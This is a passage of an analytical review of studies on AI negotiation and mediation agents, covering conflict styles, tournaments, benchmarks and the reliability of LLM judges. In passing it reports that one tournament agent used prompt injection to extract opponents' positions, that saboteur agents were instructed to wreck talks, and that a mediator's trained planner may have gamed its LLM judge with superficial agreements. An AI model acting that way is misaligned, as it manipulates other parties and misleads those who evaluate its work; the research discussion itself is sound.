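Suppose going back to court is worth 20 points to Gong, 60 less than the second deal and 70 less than the third, and mediation succeeds at the rates in AgentMediation, 82% for default agents and 29% when one party competes. As a default agent seeking the second deal, Gong averages 20 + 0.82 × 60 = 69 points. By competing for the third deal, Gong averages 20 + 0.29 × 70 = 40. Competing earns Gong 10 more points when there is a deal but 29 fewer on average.

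Competing would start to benefit Gong if Gong's fallback, going to court, were worth more than about 75 points, because Gong would then lose very little from an impasse.

### Greedy parties in a six-party game

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise about a large building project, such as an airport. Six parties, including a developer, a funder and groups that want restrictions on the project, negotiate over five issues with 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret table that scores deals out of 100, and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the developer and the funder, get their minimum. Only 55 of the 720 deals can pass. After 24 turns, the developer makes a final proposal. If the proposal fails, each party normally gets its minimum score.

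In the standard version, every agent's instructions are to compromise and to prefer any acceptable deal to none. A greedy agent's instructions are to maximise its own score while still aiming for an agreement, which is close to the competing style. An adversarial agent's instructions are to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. This agent has a different goal rather than a different conflict style, because it scores highest when there is no deal.

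| Agents that don't compromise (all played by GPT-4) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions | 57% |
| Greedy developer | 27% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| One saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

With about 20 runs per version, only the greedy developer's effect is clearly too large to be chance. The developer has unusual power because it writes the final proposal and can veto any deal. A deal can still pass if one party without a veto rejects it, so a greedy party without a veto can do less damage here than a competing party can in AgentMediation.

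Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the final proposal could over-reward a greedy party at the expense of the others, including the developer. When a saboteur had an assigned target, that target scored less in the final deal. But greed also led to fewer deals. The formula above gives the break-even point, since a party's fallback here is its minimum. The greedy party that wanted restrictions would need a 42% larger gain over its minimum per deal (81 / 57 = 1.42), and the greedy developer would need three times the gain. The first is conceivable, but tripling the gain would be hard with scores capped at 100.

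GPT-3.5 agents given the same instructions did not make proposals that matched them, so telling a weak model to be greedy may have little effect. Both models are now very old.

### Warmth and dominance in a tournament

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent met every other one in both roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations. Agents that reached no deal scored nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

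GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth means being friendly and sympathetic and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance means being firm or forceful and advocating for one's own needs, for example by opening with an ambitious offer.

Dominance is fairly close to assertiveness, but warmth is only loosely related to cooperativeness. A warm agent can be charming and still refuse to concede on price, and Kilmann's bullying collaborator is cooperative without being warm. Allowing for that, a cold and dominant prompt most resembles competing, a warm and dominant one collaborating, and a warm and submissive one accommodating. Avoiding has no good equivalent, since a prompt low on both traits may just lack instructions about manner. Compromising has none either, because it is a way of settling an issue and could go with any mixture of the two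 traits.

The table below shows how much more or less an agent earned if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. The figures come from the published regression coefficients, and "no clear effect" means not statistically significant.

| Negotiation | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
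| Table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warm agents earned less per deal in three of the four negotiations but more overall in all four, because they reached more deals. One published transcript shows how they lose value. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy, which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, offered a chair for $100. The buyer replied that a local shop had a similar one for $120. That higher price gave the buyer a good reason to pay $100, but Mr. Nice Guy lowered its price to $90, then $85, then $80.

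Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT's business school, writes that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, but the regressions link impasses to coldness rather than assertiveness. An agent could therefore push for its own interests without losing deals as long as it stayed friendly. The estimates favour something like collaborating over something like competing. In the employment negotiation, an agent that scored 80 for both dominance and warmth would average about 1,660 points, compared with 1,530 for one that scored 80 for dominance and 20 for warmth.

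The other side also had a better experience with warm agents, according to a questionnaire that the agents filled in after each negotiation. Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching a deal at all. Among completed deals, 50 extra points of warmth raised the rating by at most a few hundredths of a point. In a separate check with 228 sets of ratings, agents' guesses at how people had felt about a negotiation correlated moderately with those people's own answers (0.58).

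Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random in the tournament, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, and the tournament's size doesn't fix this. Other features of the prompts clearly mattered. The prompt that earned the most points in the contract negotiations made its agent analyse priorities, limits and possible trades before each offer, and keep that analysis private. One of the best agents at claiming value got its opponents to reveal their positions through prompt injection, which means sending a message with instructions meant to take control of the other model. That agent ranked in the bottom 12% on its counterparts' ratings.

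### When almost every negotiation ends in a deal

Warmth helped the agents that used it in the tournament because many negotiations ended in an impasse (25% to 37%, depending on the scenario). Newer models may reach an impasse much less often.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a counterpart in TERMS-Bench. A fixed program chose the counterpart's offers, and a language model only put them into words. The program had access to both sides' limits, so it could measure how much of the range between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest each model captured. The results below cover the cases where a deal was possible.

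| Model | Deal rate | Share captured per deal | Average share, counting impasses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate but captured much less value than Claude Opus 4.6, so ranking negotiators by deal rate would put a poor bargainer first. GLM-5.1 captured the most value per deal, but a few more impasses lowered its overall average to Claude Opus 4.6's level.

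GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the tournament, missed almost half of the possible deals. The other twelve models missed at most 5%, so warmth could add few deals for them. If warmth still makes an agent concede more in each deal, a warm prompt could lower a newer model's average payoff. I would not assume that the original result holds for a current model without repeating the tournament with one.

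TERMS-Bench also has some evidence that toughness works against newer models. Most of them captured the least from a counterpart that bargained hard and used pressuring language. The strongest models nearly always closed the deal, so most of what they lost must have gone to the counterpart. Friendly language seems to work too. Every model captured less when the counterpart's wording reflected its real attitude than when it was neutral, and Zhang and colleagues think warm language led models to concede too much. A counterpart might exploit this by sounding warm while holding firm on the price.

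*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and custom-built statistical agents in bargaining games with several players. Here too, aggression was profitable, and the statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often rejected them. An agent loses much less from a rejected proposal than from an impasse if it can make another proposal.

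### Bargaining for real people

In Anthropic's field experiment *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. One asked to come across as nice and "not a haggler", while another wanted hard negotiation and low opening offers. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market and honoured the 186 deals made in one of them, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

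Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Asking for it made no statistically significant difference to the chance of selling an item. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, and almost all of the gap disappeared once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was not a significant difference either.

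The choice of model had clearer effects. In two of the markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions.

That conclusion is too strong, at least for buyers. The published p-value (0.778) implies a margin of error of nearly $4 on the effect of aggressive buying, so aggressive buying could save more than $3, which is more than having Opus saves. Anthropic also assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly users may have differed in what they owned and wanted. Correcting for the asking price may also remove part of the effect of an aggressive style, since asking for a lot is one way to compete. As Anthropic notes, Imas, Lee and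 Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

The stakes in this market were also low. The traders were colleagues, the median price was $12, and an agent that failed to agree with one buyer could try another, which a landlord and tenant arguing over a deposit cannot do.

### Does everyone have an incentive to compete?

If every user can choose an agent's style, each might choose competing for private advantage and leave everyone worse off. The table below shows how this could happen in the dispute between Sun and Gong. Two collaborators agree on a full refund and an immediate move. If only one party competes, the two still reach a deal every time, but on better terms for the competing party. If both compete, one negotiation in ten ends with both issues split evenly and the rest end in an impasse, which is worth 20 points to each side.

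| | Sun collaborates | Sun competes |
|---|---|---|
| Gong collaborates | Gong 80, Sun 70 | Gong 40, Sun 85 |
| Gong competes | Gong 90, Sun 35 | Gong 23, Sun 23 |

Gong gains 10 points by competing against a collaborating Sun, and Sun would gain 15 by competing against a collaborating Gong. If both compete, each gets 23.

Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Here, if Sun competes, Gong does better by collaborating (40 points) than by competing too (23). Each side wants to be the only one competing, so each benefits from committing to compete before the other does and making sure the other knows. Two users who choose their agents' styles without knowing each other's choice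 will sometimes both choose to compete.

The problem arises in practice only if a party gains by competing alone and both sides lose when everyone competes. In this example, Gong gains from competing alone only if at least 86% of the talks still succeed. At the 29% success rate from AgentMediation, Gong would lose heavily and have no reason to compete, although mutual competition does great harm there. In the price negotiations by Jeon and colleagues, competitive sellers earned more than altruistic ones, but competitive agents nearly always reached a deal, so they did each other little harm. Each experiment therefore supports only one of the two conditions.

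The tournament doesn't show the problem clearly either. In the rental negotiation, 50 extra points of warmth raised an agent's score by about 226 points and its counterpart's by about 325. An agent therefore did worse against a cold opponent, but had no reason to be cold itself. In the chair negotiation, 50 extra points of dominance earned an agent about $3 and cost its counterpart about $2.50. This is almost a pure transfer, so the effects would roughly cancel out if both sides became more dominant.

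A power imbalance could change these incentives. Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers, who says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway. For example, a large landlord facing a tenant who can't afford to go to court could compete without causing many impasses.

People may also choose competing when it doesn't pay. Among the 157 entrants who submitted a prompt in both rounds of the tournament, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant after feedback on the first round, even though warmth had been associated with higher earnings in that round. Some may have been preparing for different scenarios, but Walsh reports that many entrants had assumed from the start that a ruthless agent would do best. Experience may not correct this belief quickly. In Project Deal, people rated deals made by Haiku and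 Opus as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred their results with Haiku.

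## Can an AI mediator make up for a difficult style?

Some users will tell their agents to compete even when competing doesn't benefit them, so a mediator that could undo some of the damage would be useful. ProMediate and SoCRATES test this by running the same disputes with and without an AI mediator. In ProMediate the mediators help a little at best, and in SoCRATES they help much less when the parties compete. Both testbeds give every party the same style, so neither can show whether a mediator would protect a party with the default style from a single competing one.

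### Deciding when to speak, and what to say

A proactive mediator decides when to speak as well as what to say. The timing can be hard to get right. Suppose Gong says for the third time that his figure hasn't changed. Sun may be about to walk out, in which case the mediator should speak at once. But Sun may also be about to offer a later moving date, and an interruption could stop Sun from making that offer.

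Liu and colleagues built two mediators. The generic one uses one simple prompt to decide whether to speak and another to decide what to say. The first describes it as a helpful assistant in a group chat and tells it to speak if the talks have stalled or drifted, or if it could clear up a disagreement. It is told to stay quiet if the conversation is flowing well or if it isn't sure. The second prompt tells it to write a friendly message that might sum up progress, point out shared goals or suggest a solution.

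The other mediator, which Liu and colleagues call socially intelligent, first looks for four kinds of trouble: parties who see the situation differently, negative emotions, faulty reasoning, and a breakdown in communication. It has to name who has the problem and on which issue. It then rates its motivation to step in from 1 to 5, and speaks only if the rating passes a threshold.

The social mediator comes up with three possible responses, rates how well each would deal with the problem, and delivers the best one in at most four sentences. Its prompt describes four schools of human mediation as inspiration. The examples below are invented.

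| School | What the mediator does | What it might say to Sun and Gong |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | asks questions and lets the parties find a solution | "Gong, what do you need the refund for?" |
| Evaluative | gives an opinion on the case | "A court would probably award less than today's full price." |
| Transformative | helps the parties understand each other | "Sun, can you say in your own words why Gong feels cheated?" |
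| Problem-solving | pushes for a settlement | "Would 15,000 and six more months in the flat work for you both?" |

The two mediators also differ in ways unrelated to theories of mediation. The social one has the role of mediator rather than assistant, does more reasoning before it speaks, and is instructed to step in, ideally every five to seven turns. If it gets better results, any of these differences could be the reason. A generic mediator with the same role, amount of reasoning and target for how often to step in would be a fairer comparison.

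*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on AI facilitators, describes ProMediate's agent as speaking at fixed intervals. Ziyi Liu is the first author of both papers. The description is a bit too strong, since the published prompts let the mediator stay silent, but the five-to-seven-turn target does work somewhat like a timer.

### Does the social mediator help most in hard cases?

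ProMediate measures consensus change, the average agreement in the last ten turns minus the average in the first ten. The figures below are points on a 100-point scale, averaged over 30 conversations, five for each of the six cases, with GPT-4.1 as the mediator.

| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator | Social minus no mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 | +3.82 |
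| None (default agents) | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 | +0.03 |
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 | +3.85 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 | −4.24 |

In ProMediate, the social mediator adds 3.8 points over having no mediator when parties compete, and almost exactly the same when they accommodate. This is the relevant comparison for a group deciding whether to use a mediator at all. Microsoft Research says in a blog post about ProMediate that the social mediator's advantage shows up clearly when parties compete. That is true of its lead over the generic mediator, which is 3.6 points with competing parties and 2.5 with accommodating ones.

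The paper's claim that the social mediator is more effective in hard cases than in easy ones depends on how it groups the styles. Liu and colleagues count both accommodating and avoiding as easy. The social mediator helped with one and hurt with the other, so it made almost no difference across the two (17.9 points, against 18.1 without a mediator). This grouping makes competing look like the only style where the social mediator helps.

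The social mediator's 3.8 points helped competing parties more relative to the little progress they made by themselves, raising their consensus change by 56%, compared with 21% for accommodating parties. But a mediator's job is to deal with the disagreement that remains, and by that measure the ranking can reverse. If both groups had started at 40 points, for example, competing parties would have ended at about 47 without a mediator and accommodating parties at about 59. The same 3.8 points would then remove 7% of the remaining disagreement between competing parties and 9% between accommodating ones. Liu and colleagues report average changes by style but not starting levels, so we can't do this calculation with real numbers.

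The differences may also be noise, since the results have no error bars. If consensus change varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two sets of 30 would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is larger than any effect in the last column.

The choice of model seems to matter about as much as the mediator's design. In one case, the consensus change with the social mediator was 9.3 points using o4-mini, 9.0 using GPT-4.1, and 4.7 using Claude Sonnet 4.

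### Why mediation may backfire with avoiding parties

When the parties had an avoiding style, consensus rose less with either mediator than with no mediator. ProMediate's avoiding parties start with the easy issues, so without a mediator they might never argue about the price. A mediator that notices the gap and asks about the price brings the disagreement into the open, and the consensus score falls.

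An intervention that temporarily lowers consensus could still be good mediation. Liu and colleagues call this constructive friction and argue that it can prepare the way for a more lasting agreement. They found almost no correlation (0.01) between an LLM judge's rating of an intervention's quality and the change in consensus over the next few turns.

The drop should then be temporary, but consensus change already uses the last ten turns, and the avoiding groups had not caught up by then. They also made less than half as much progress each time they discussed an issue with the social mediator as they did without one. The talks may have ended too soon for the benefits to appear, or the mediator may have disrupted a sensible way of working through the issues. Telling these apart would require checking whether the mediated groups settled more of the contentious issues, even if their average score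 was lower.

### Was the social mediator really faster?

Liu and colleagues report that the social mediator responded 77% faster than the generic one with competing parties, in 3.71 seconds instead of 15.98. But they define response time as the number of turns between a fall in consensus and the mediator's next message, so it isn't clear what the seconds refer to. If they are real seconds, they may mostly reflect how quickly a model produces text, which would be a strange thing to measure in simulated talks that take one to three hours to run.

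The latency figures make more sense if they are counted in turns. A mediator that spoke every six turns without reading anything would take 3.5 turns on average to speak after a fall in consensus. The social mediator's averages for the four kinds of party range from 3.00 to 5.69. It could have produced these averages by following the instruction to speak every five to seven turns, so they aren't evidence that it recognised trouble sooner. The definition also makes latency infinite if the mediator never speaks again, and the paper doesn't explain how an average can include such cases.

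According to the blog post, the social mediator also "hit the right moments". The closest measure of this is how much the trend in consensus improved from the five turns before an intervention to the five turns after. The generic mediator's interventions scored higher than the social mediator's with competing parties (1.75 against 0.59), and also with accommodating and default parties. The social mediator spoke more often, so its smaller improvements may have added up to a larger total. The measure also favours a mediator that waits until consensus has dropped, because consensus often recovers after a drop even without an intervention.

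### Eight mediators and 40 disputes

SoCRATES is a larger test. It uses 40 disputes that default agents had failed to settle by themselves, drawn from eight fields such as healthcare and business. Yun and colleagues ran each dispute under 15 conditions. One is the original dispute, three add a conflict style, and the others add a third party, a longer history, emotional reactivity or cultural profiles. Eight models each mediated all 600 combinations once.

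The mediators all use the same two prompts, which are much like those of ProMediate's generic mediator. SoCRATES therefore compares models rather than designs.

The SoCRATES project page gives an example of a good intervention. A co-creator forced out of a tech company wants a share of the company, but it will pay only cash because it fears for its next round of financing. The mediator suggests that the real issue is how to recognise the co-creator without putting the financing at risk, and asks both sides for their bottom line on a mixed package. The co-creator gives a bottom line of 3% of the company in non-voting shares, $45 million and a title. By turn 25, both sides have moved towards a guaranteed payment plus a further amount that depends on later results.

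Yun and colleagues score each mediator by consensus gain, the percentage by which it reduces the disagreement that would remain without a mediator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average at 34.4%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest at 15.7%. These scores don't establish the limits of AI mediators, even for models from the first half of 2026, because the study used the full GPT-5.4 to write the disputes but tested only its smaller version as a mediator.

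All three conflict styles reduced the gain. Competing reduced it by 18.9 to 64.1 percentage points, depending on the mediator, and accommodating by 13.8 to 66.8. Avoiding reduced it less.

Qwen3-235B was one of the better mediators overall, but it had the largest drop with both competing and accommodating parties. Its median gain in three runs of the original disputes was 55.8%. Subtracting the drops leaves about −8% with competing parties and −11% with accommodating ones, so by this measure the parties would have done better without it. The drops come from one run rather than the median, but the runs were similar enough that both results would almost certainly be negative either way.

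Accommodating parties are just as hard to mediate as competing ones, but the reason is much less obvious because accommodating parties put the other side first.

### When there is little disagreement left to remove

The explanation may lie partly in the formula. An LLM judge rates agreement on each issue from 1 to 5, and Yun and colleagues convert the ratings to a score from 0 to 1 and average them. If U is the final score without a mediator and M is the final score with one, then

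consensus gain = 100 × (M − U) / (1 − U)

The denominator of the gain is the disagreement that the mediator could have removed. When there is little disagreement to remove, small changes in the score cause large changes in the gain.

| Score without mediator (U) | Score with mediator (M) | Change in score | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −12.5% |
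| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −50% |

If the judge gives three issues in a four-issue dispute a 5 and the last a 4 without a mediator, U is 0.9375. If the mediated run differs only in that the last issue gets a 3, the gain is −100%. If the parties agree on everything without a mediator, U is 1 and the formula would divide by zero, so Yun and colleagues use the plain change in the score instead. That change can't be positive, so a mediator can't earn credit in a dispute that the parties would have settled by themselves.

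A high score without a mediator also biases the average downwards. The mediated and unmediated runs are separate simulations, so they will differ by chance even if the mediator does nothing useful. Suppose that half of all runs end at 0.5 and half at 0.9, with or without a mediator. There are four equally likely pairs:

- Both runs end at 0.5, or both end at 0.9. The gain is 0% in either case.
- The unmediated run ends at 0.5 and the mediated one at 0.9. The gain is 100 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.
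- The unmediated run ends at 0.9 and the mediated one at 0.5. The gain is 100 × −0.4 / 0.1 = −400%.

The average gain is −80%, even though the mediator makes no difference. If the runs had ended at 0.1 or 0.3, the average would have been only about −2%. So if Yun and colleagues calculate the gain for each pair of runs and then average the gains, as their definition implies, a mediator will look worse with parties who mostly agree anyway. Averaging the scores before applying the formula would remove this bias, and the mediator would get 0% in both examples.

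### Is this what happened with accommodating parties?

To tell whether an AI mediator can make up for a difficult style, we would need each style's scores without a mediator. Yun and colleagues ran simulations without a mediator to calculate the gains from mediation, but they report only the gains.

The other testbeds suggest that accommodating parties leave a mediator less to do. In ProMediate, accommodating parties gained 18.7 points of consensus with no mediator, compared with 11.4 for default agents and 6.8 for competing ones. In AgentMediation, groups of accommodating parties nearly always settled, but Chen and colleagues thought much of their agreement was superficial. Neither testbed is a direct check on SoCRATES, because ProMediate's accommodating style is milder and AgentMediation always has a mediator.

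The way Yun and colleagues chose the disputes makes the problem worse. They checked that default agents failed to settle them, but did not repeat this check after adding a style. Two parties who can't agree while pursuing their own interests may well agree once both are told to put the other side first.

Some disputes might settle on a fresh attempt even without a change of style. A dispute that default agents fail to settle 70% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) and getting into SoCRATES. It would still settle 30% of the time in a new run without a mediator. Mediators may therefore look better on the original disputes than in the other 14 conditions, regardless of what those conditions add.

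This selection effect is probably fairly small, though. When Yun and colleagues made both parties emotionally composed, several mediators did about as well as in the original disputes, and cultural profiles lowered the gain only slightly. Neither condition had a new check for failure, so if selection alone could produce a 60-point drop, both should have shown one.

Part of the explanation could also be that accommodating parties really are harder to mediate. A mediator in SoCRATES has to work out from the dialogue what each party cares about. If Gong says that any refund would be fine and Sun says that Gong can stay as long as he likes, the mediator can't tell which issue matters more to each of them. Both parties in the experiment are accommodating, so the suggestion by Yun and colleagues that one-sided conflicts require a special skill doesn't fit it.

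I think the accommodating result probably comes largely from the formula, while the competing result is more likely to be real. The formula works best when the parties would end far apart without a mediator, as competing parties presumably do. Both results would be easy to check if Yun and colleagues published the scores without a mediator.

Accommodating parties also may not need more consensus. A good human mediator might slow Gong down and ask whether he can afford the refund he has just accepted. This could reopen an issue and lower the score, while a mediator that hurried him into signing would score well.

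### Why earlier was better, and more often was not

Yun and colleagues also measured how much consensus rose in the five turns after each intervention, as a share of the disagreement at that point. Early interventions helped most in talks with a difficult style or volatile emotions, while later ones helped most in talks with three parties or a long history.

Their explanation is that a mediator has to change how parties see the dispute before their positions harden. If the mediator asks early on what Gong needs the money for, he can answer without losing face. Once he has said three times that his figure is final, any concession means going back on his word. With a language model, the three refusals in the transcript may also make a fourth more likely. When a dispute has many parties or a long history, the difficulty is keeping track of everything, so a summary is more useful later, once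 there is something to summarise.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The mediators chose when to speak, so early and late interventions took place in different circumstances. The parties may also settle the easiest issues first, leaving only the hard ones for late interventions. Yun and colleagues scale every conversation to the same length, so the final stretch of a failed negotiation is always the part just before it broke down. If competing parties fail more often, their late interventions will look ineffective even if the timing didn't matter. A better experiment would copy a dialogue, have the mediator deliver its message at turn 5 in one copy and turn 25 in another, and compare how the talks end.

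Speaking early and often was clearly not enough. The table below covers five of the eight mediators, with averages over all 15 conditions.

| Mediator | Share of party turns on which it spoke | First message, as share of the conversation | Timeliness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 31.0% | 79.9 | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 42.8% | 75.8 | 31.9% |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6% | 45.6% | 72.0 | 20.4% |
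| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3% | 26.9% | 84.6 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 25.3% | 84.6 | 15.7% |

Timeliness is 100 if the mediator responds at once to a fall in consensus and 0 if it says nothing for ten turns. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B have the best timeliness but the two worst gains. A mediator can score high on timeliness just by talking all the time, because it will then always speak soon after a fall.

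DeepSeek-V3.2 and Nemotron-3-120B spoke about equally rarely, but DeepSeek-V3.2 removed 50% more disagreement. Much of the difference must therefore come from what the mediator says rather than how often it speaks.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues found something similar with real people, in group tasks rather than disputes. They had a model analyze 432 conversations between groups of three and an AI facilitator, then write rules for when and how to speak. The final 53 rules include staying silent during rapid exchanges and putting one focused question to one person. In 462 new conversations, a facilitator with these rules took 24.7% fewer turns than facilitators with hand-written prompts. People reported less friction (1.42 instead of 1.60 on a five-point scale), but the groups were no more likely to reach agreement.

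The new conversations took place later and involved different people, so the comparison is not randomised. Still, the facilitator could apparently say much less without clearly worsening the outcome.

### Mediators that adapt to the parties

A mediator that recognised each party's style could presumably do better than one that treats everyone alike. It might ask Gong about the price in a less threatening way if he is avoiding, or ask what he would give in return for a higher refund if he is competing. Several projects from 2026 include parts of such a mediator, but none detects a Thomas-Kilmann style during a dispute and adapts to it.

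*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a mediator for Chinese civil disputes. It uses 972 cases from published books on mediation and tracks each party through four states, based on a psychological theory of how people gradually change their behaviour. These states describe how far a party has moved towards a resolution, whereas a conflict style describes how it argues. At each turn the mediator picks one of 11 strategies, such as asking a party to see the other's point of view or combining legal and moral arguments.

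Choosing the right strategy made a big difference. A mediator with a trained planner succeeded in 90.7% of simulated disputes, compared with 67.7% when it picked its strategies at random.

But the planner may have learned partly how to get high scores from the model that judged it. Wei and colleagues trained it first on the book cases and then by trial and error, with a language model rewarding it for resolving disputes. The second stage raised the success rate from 76.9% to 90.7%, but the parties' average progress through the four states barely changed (from 0.97 to 0.99 of a state). Wei and colleagues also found "short-cut resolutions", in which the mediator gets a superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims. I expect this to be a particular danger with accommodating parties, who agree easily.

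Another project, *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapts the mediator to how people think about cultural differences. It sorts the speaker who causes a conflict into one of three stages: not noticing a cultural difference, treating it as a threat, or insisting that everyone is basically the same. Each stage has its own recommended response. For example, when a man from Cyprus and a woman from Singapore clash over what makes a good neighbour, the mediator points to their shared wish for a pleasant place to live.

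Lee and colleagues first tested whether models could tell when to step in. Six older models read ten-turn dialogues and picked the turn where the conflict called for a mediator. They were right 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Training on similar dialogues raised accuracy to over 91%. However, the researchers had created each conflict by giving the speakers an instruction at a chosen turn. This gave the conflicts a clearer starting point than most real disputes have, and the trained models may have learned to spot the effects of the instruction.

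When Lee and colleagues tested their mediators on new dialogues and controlled for timing, training significantly improved what the mediator said for two of the three models. This test is more informative than their training data, which can't show that matching the response to the stage works better, because they kept a matched response only if it had beaten an unmatched one.

Recognising a style from the dialogue may be difficult too. *Mind or Message?* (2026) analysed 160 negotiations between agents whose true preferences the researchers knew. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but in 76.6% of the deals they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. Their guesses about what the other side wanted changed with their own stake in the issue, even when nothing about the other side had changed. A mediator has no stake, so it may avoid this mistake, but it would still have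 to infer each party's style from what that party says.

Alternatively, a mediator can ask the parties directly. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI mediator talks privately with each party before they meet, partly to learn their preferences and their attitude to the negotiation. The neutral model in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) learns each side's interests through a short conversation, while the mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) can read the preferences the parties entered. *ConflictLens* (2025) estimates a couple's conflict styles from screenshots of their arguments and lets them correct the result. It uses its own four styles and helps couples practise rather than mediating between them.

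Knowing the parties' styles may not help a mediator much. SoCRATES may already give its mediators this information, but the paper is unclear. If it does, the mediators did badly with competing parties despite knowing that they were competing. Running the same disputes with three mediators could test whether the information helps: one that knows each party's style, one that has to infer it, and one that is given a false description. If the mediator that knew the styles did no better than the one given false descriptions, there would be little point in building a better style detector.

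## How far can the scores be trusted?

Most of the results so far depend on a language model's ratings of dialogues between other agents, which often run on the same model. These ratings may be wrong, and even accurate ratings are weak evidence if a second run of the experiment would give a different result.

### Do experts agree with the judge?

The usual way to test an LLM judge is to have people rate the same dialogues. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same level, after allowing for lucky matches:

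κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters match in 70% of cases and would match in 40% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Constant differences don't affect it, so a judge that always rates one level above the experts can have a correlation of 1 and a very low kappa.

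Chen and colleagues recruited nine legal experts for AgentMediation. Three rated satisfaction in 50 mediations, three rated consensus and three rated litigation risk. The table gives the kappas.

| Score | Between experts | DeepSeek-V3 and the experts' majority | Between pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.409 to 0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.820 to 0.905 |
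| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 | 0.679 to 0.765 |

DeepSeek-V3 agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. With 50 cases, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the differences between the first two columns are too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also slightly favors DeepSeek-V3, because it is compared with the majority view of three experts, which is steadier than the view of one.

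Matching the experts' ratings is weak evidence that the satisfaction scores are accurate, because the experts had to infer from a transcript how a party felt, and they often disagreed. The scores may still be right, but there is no reliable human rating to check them against. The claim that accommodating parties agree while remaining dissatisfied depends on these scores, and on a prompt whose wording may have encouraged that result.

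The paper doesn't break the kappas down by style. A judge could rate hostile talks and finished deals correctly but misread polite stalling, and still get a decent kappa overall. This is a worry for avoiding groups because their ratings in the main experiment looked too favourable given the judge's instructions.

When scoring consensus, the three models tested (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus) agree with each other far more than any does with the experts. The models may share a bias in reading dialogues, one that lawyers don't have. Or they may just be more consistent than people, and part of the gap is noise in the experts' ratings. A larger panel of experts could distinguish these explanations, since averaging more ratings would reduce the noise but not a shared bias. Until then, a second model agreeing with a consensus score is only weak evidence that the score is right.

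### Why two tests of ProMediate's scorer disagree

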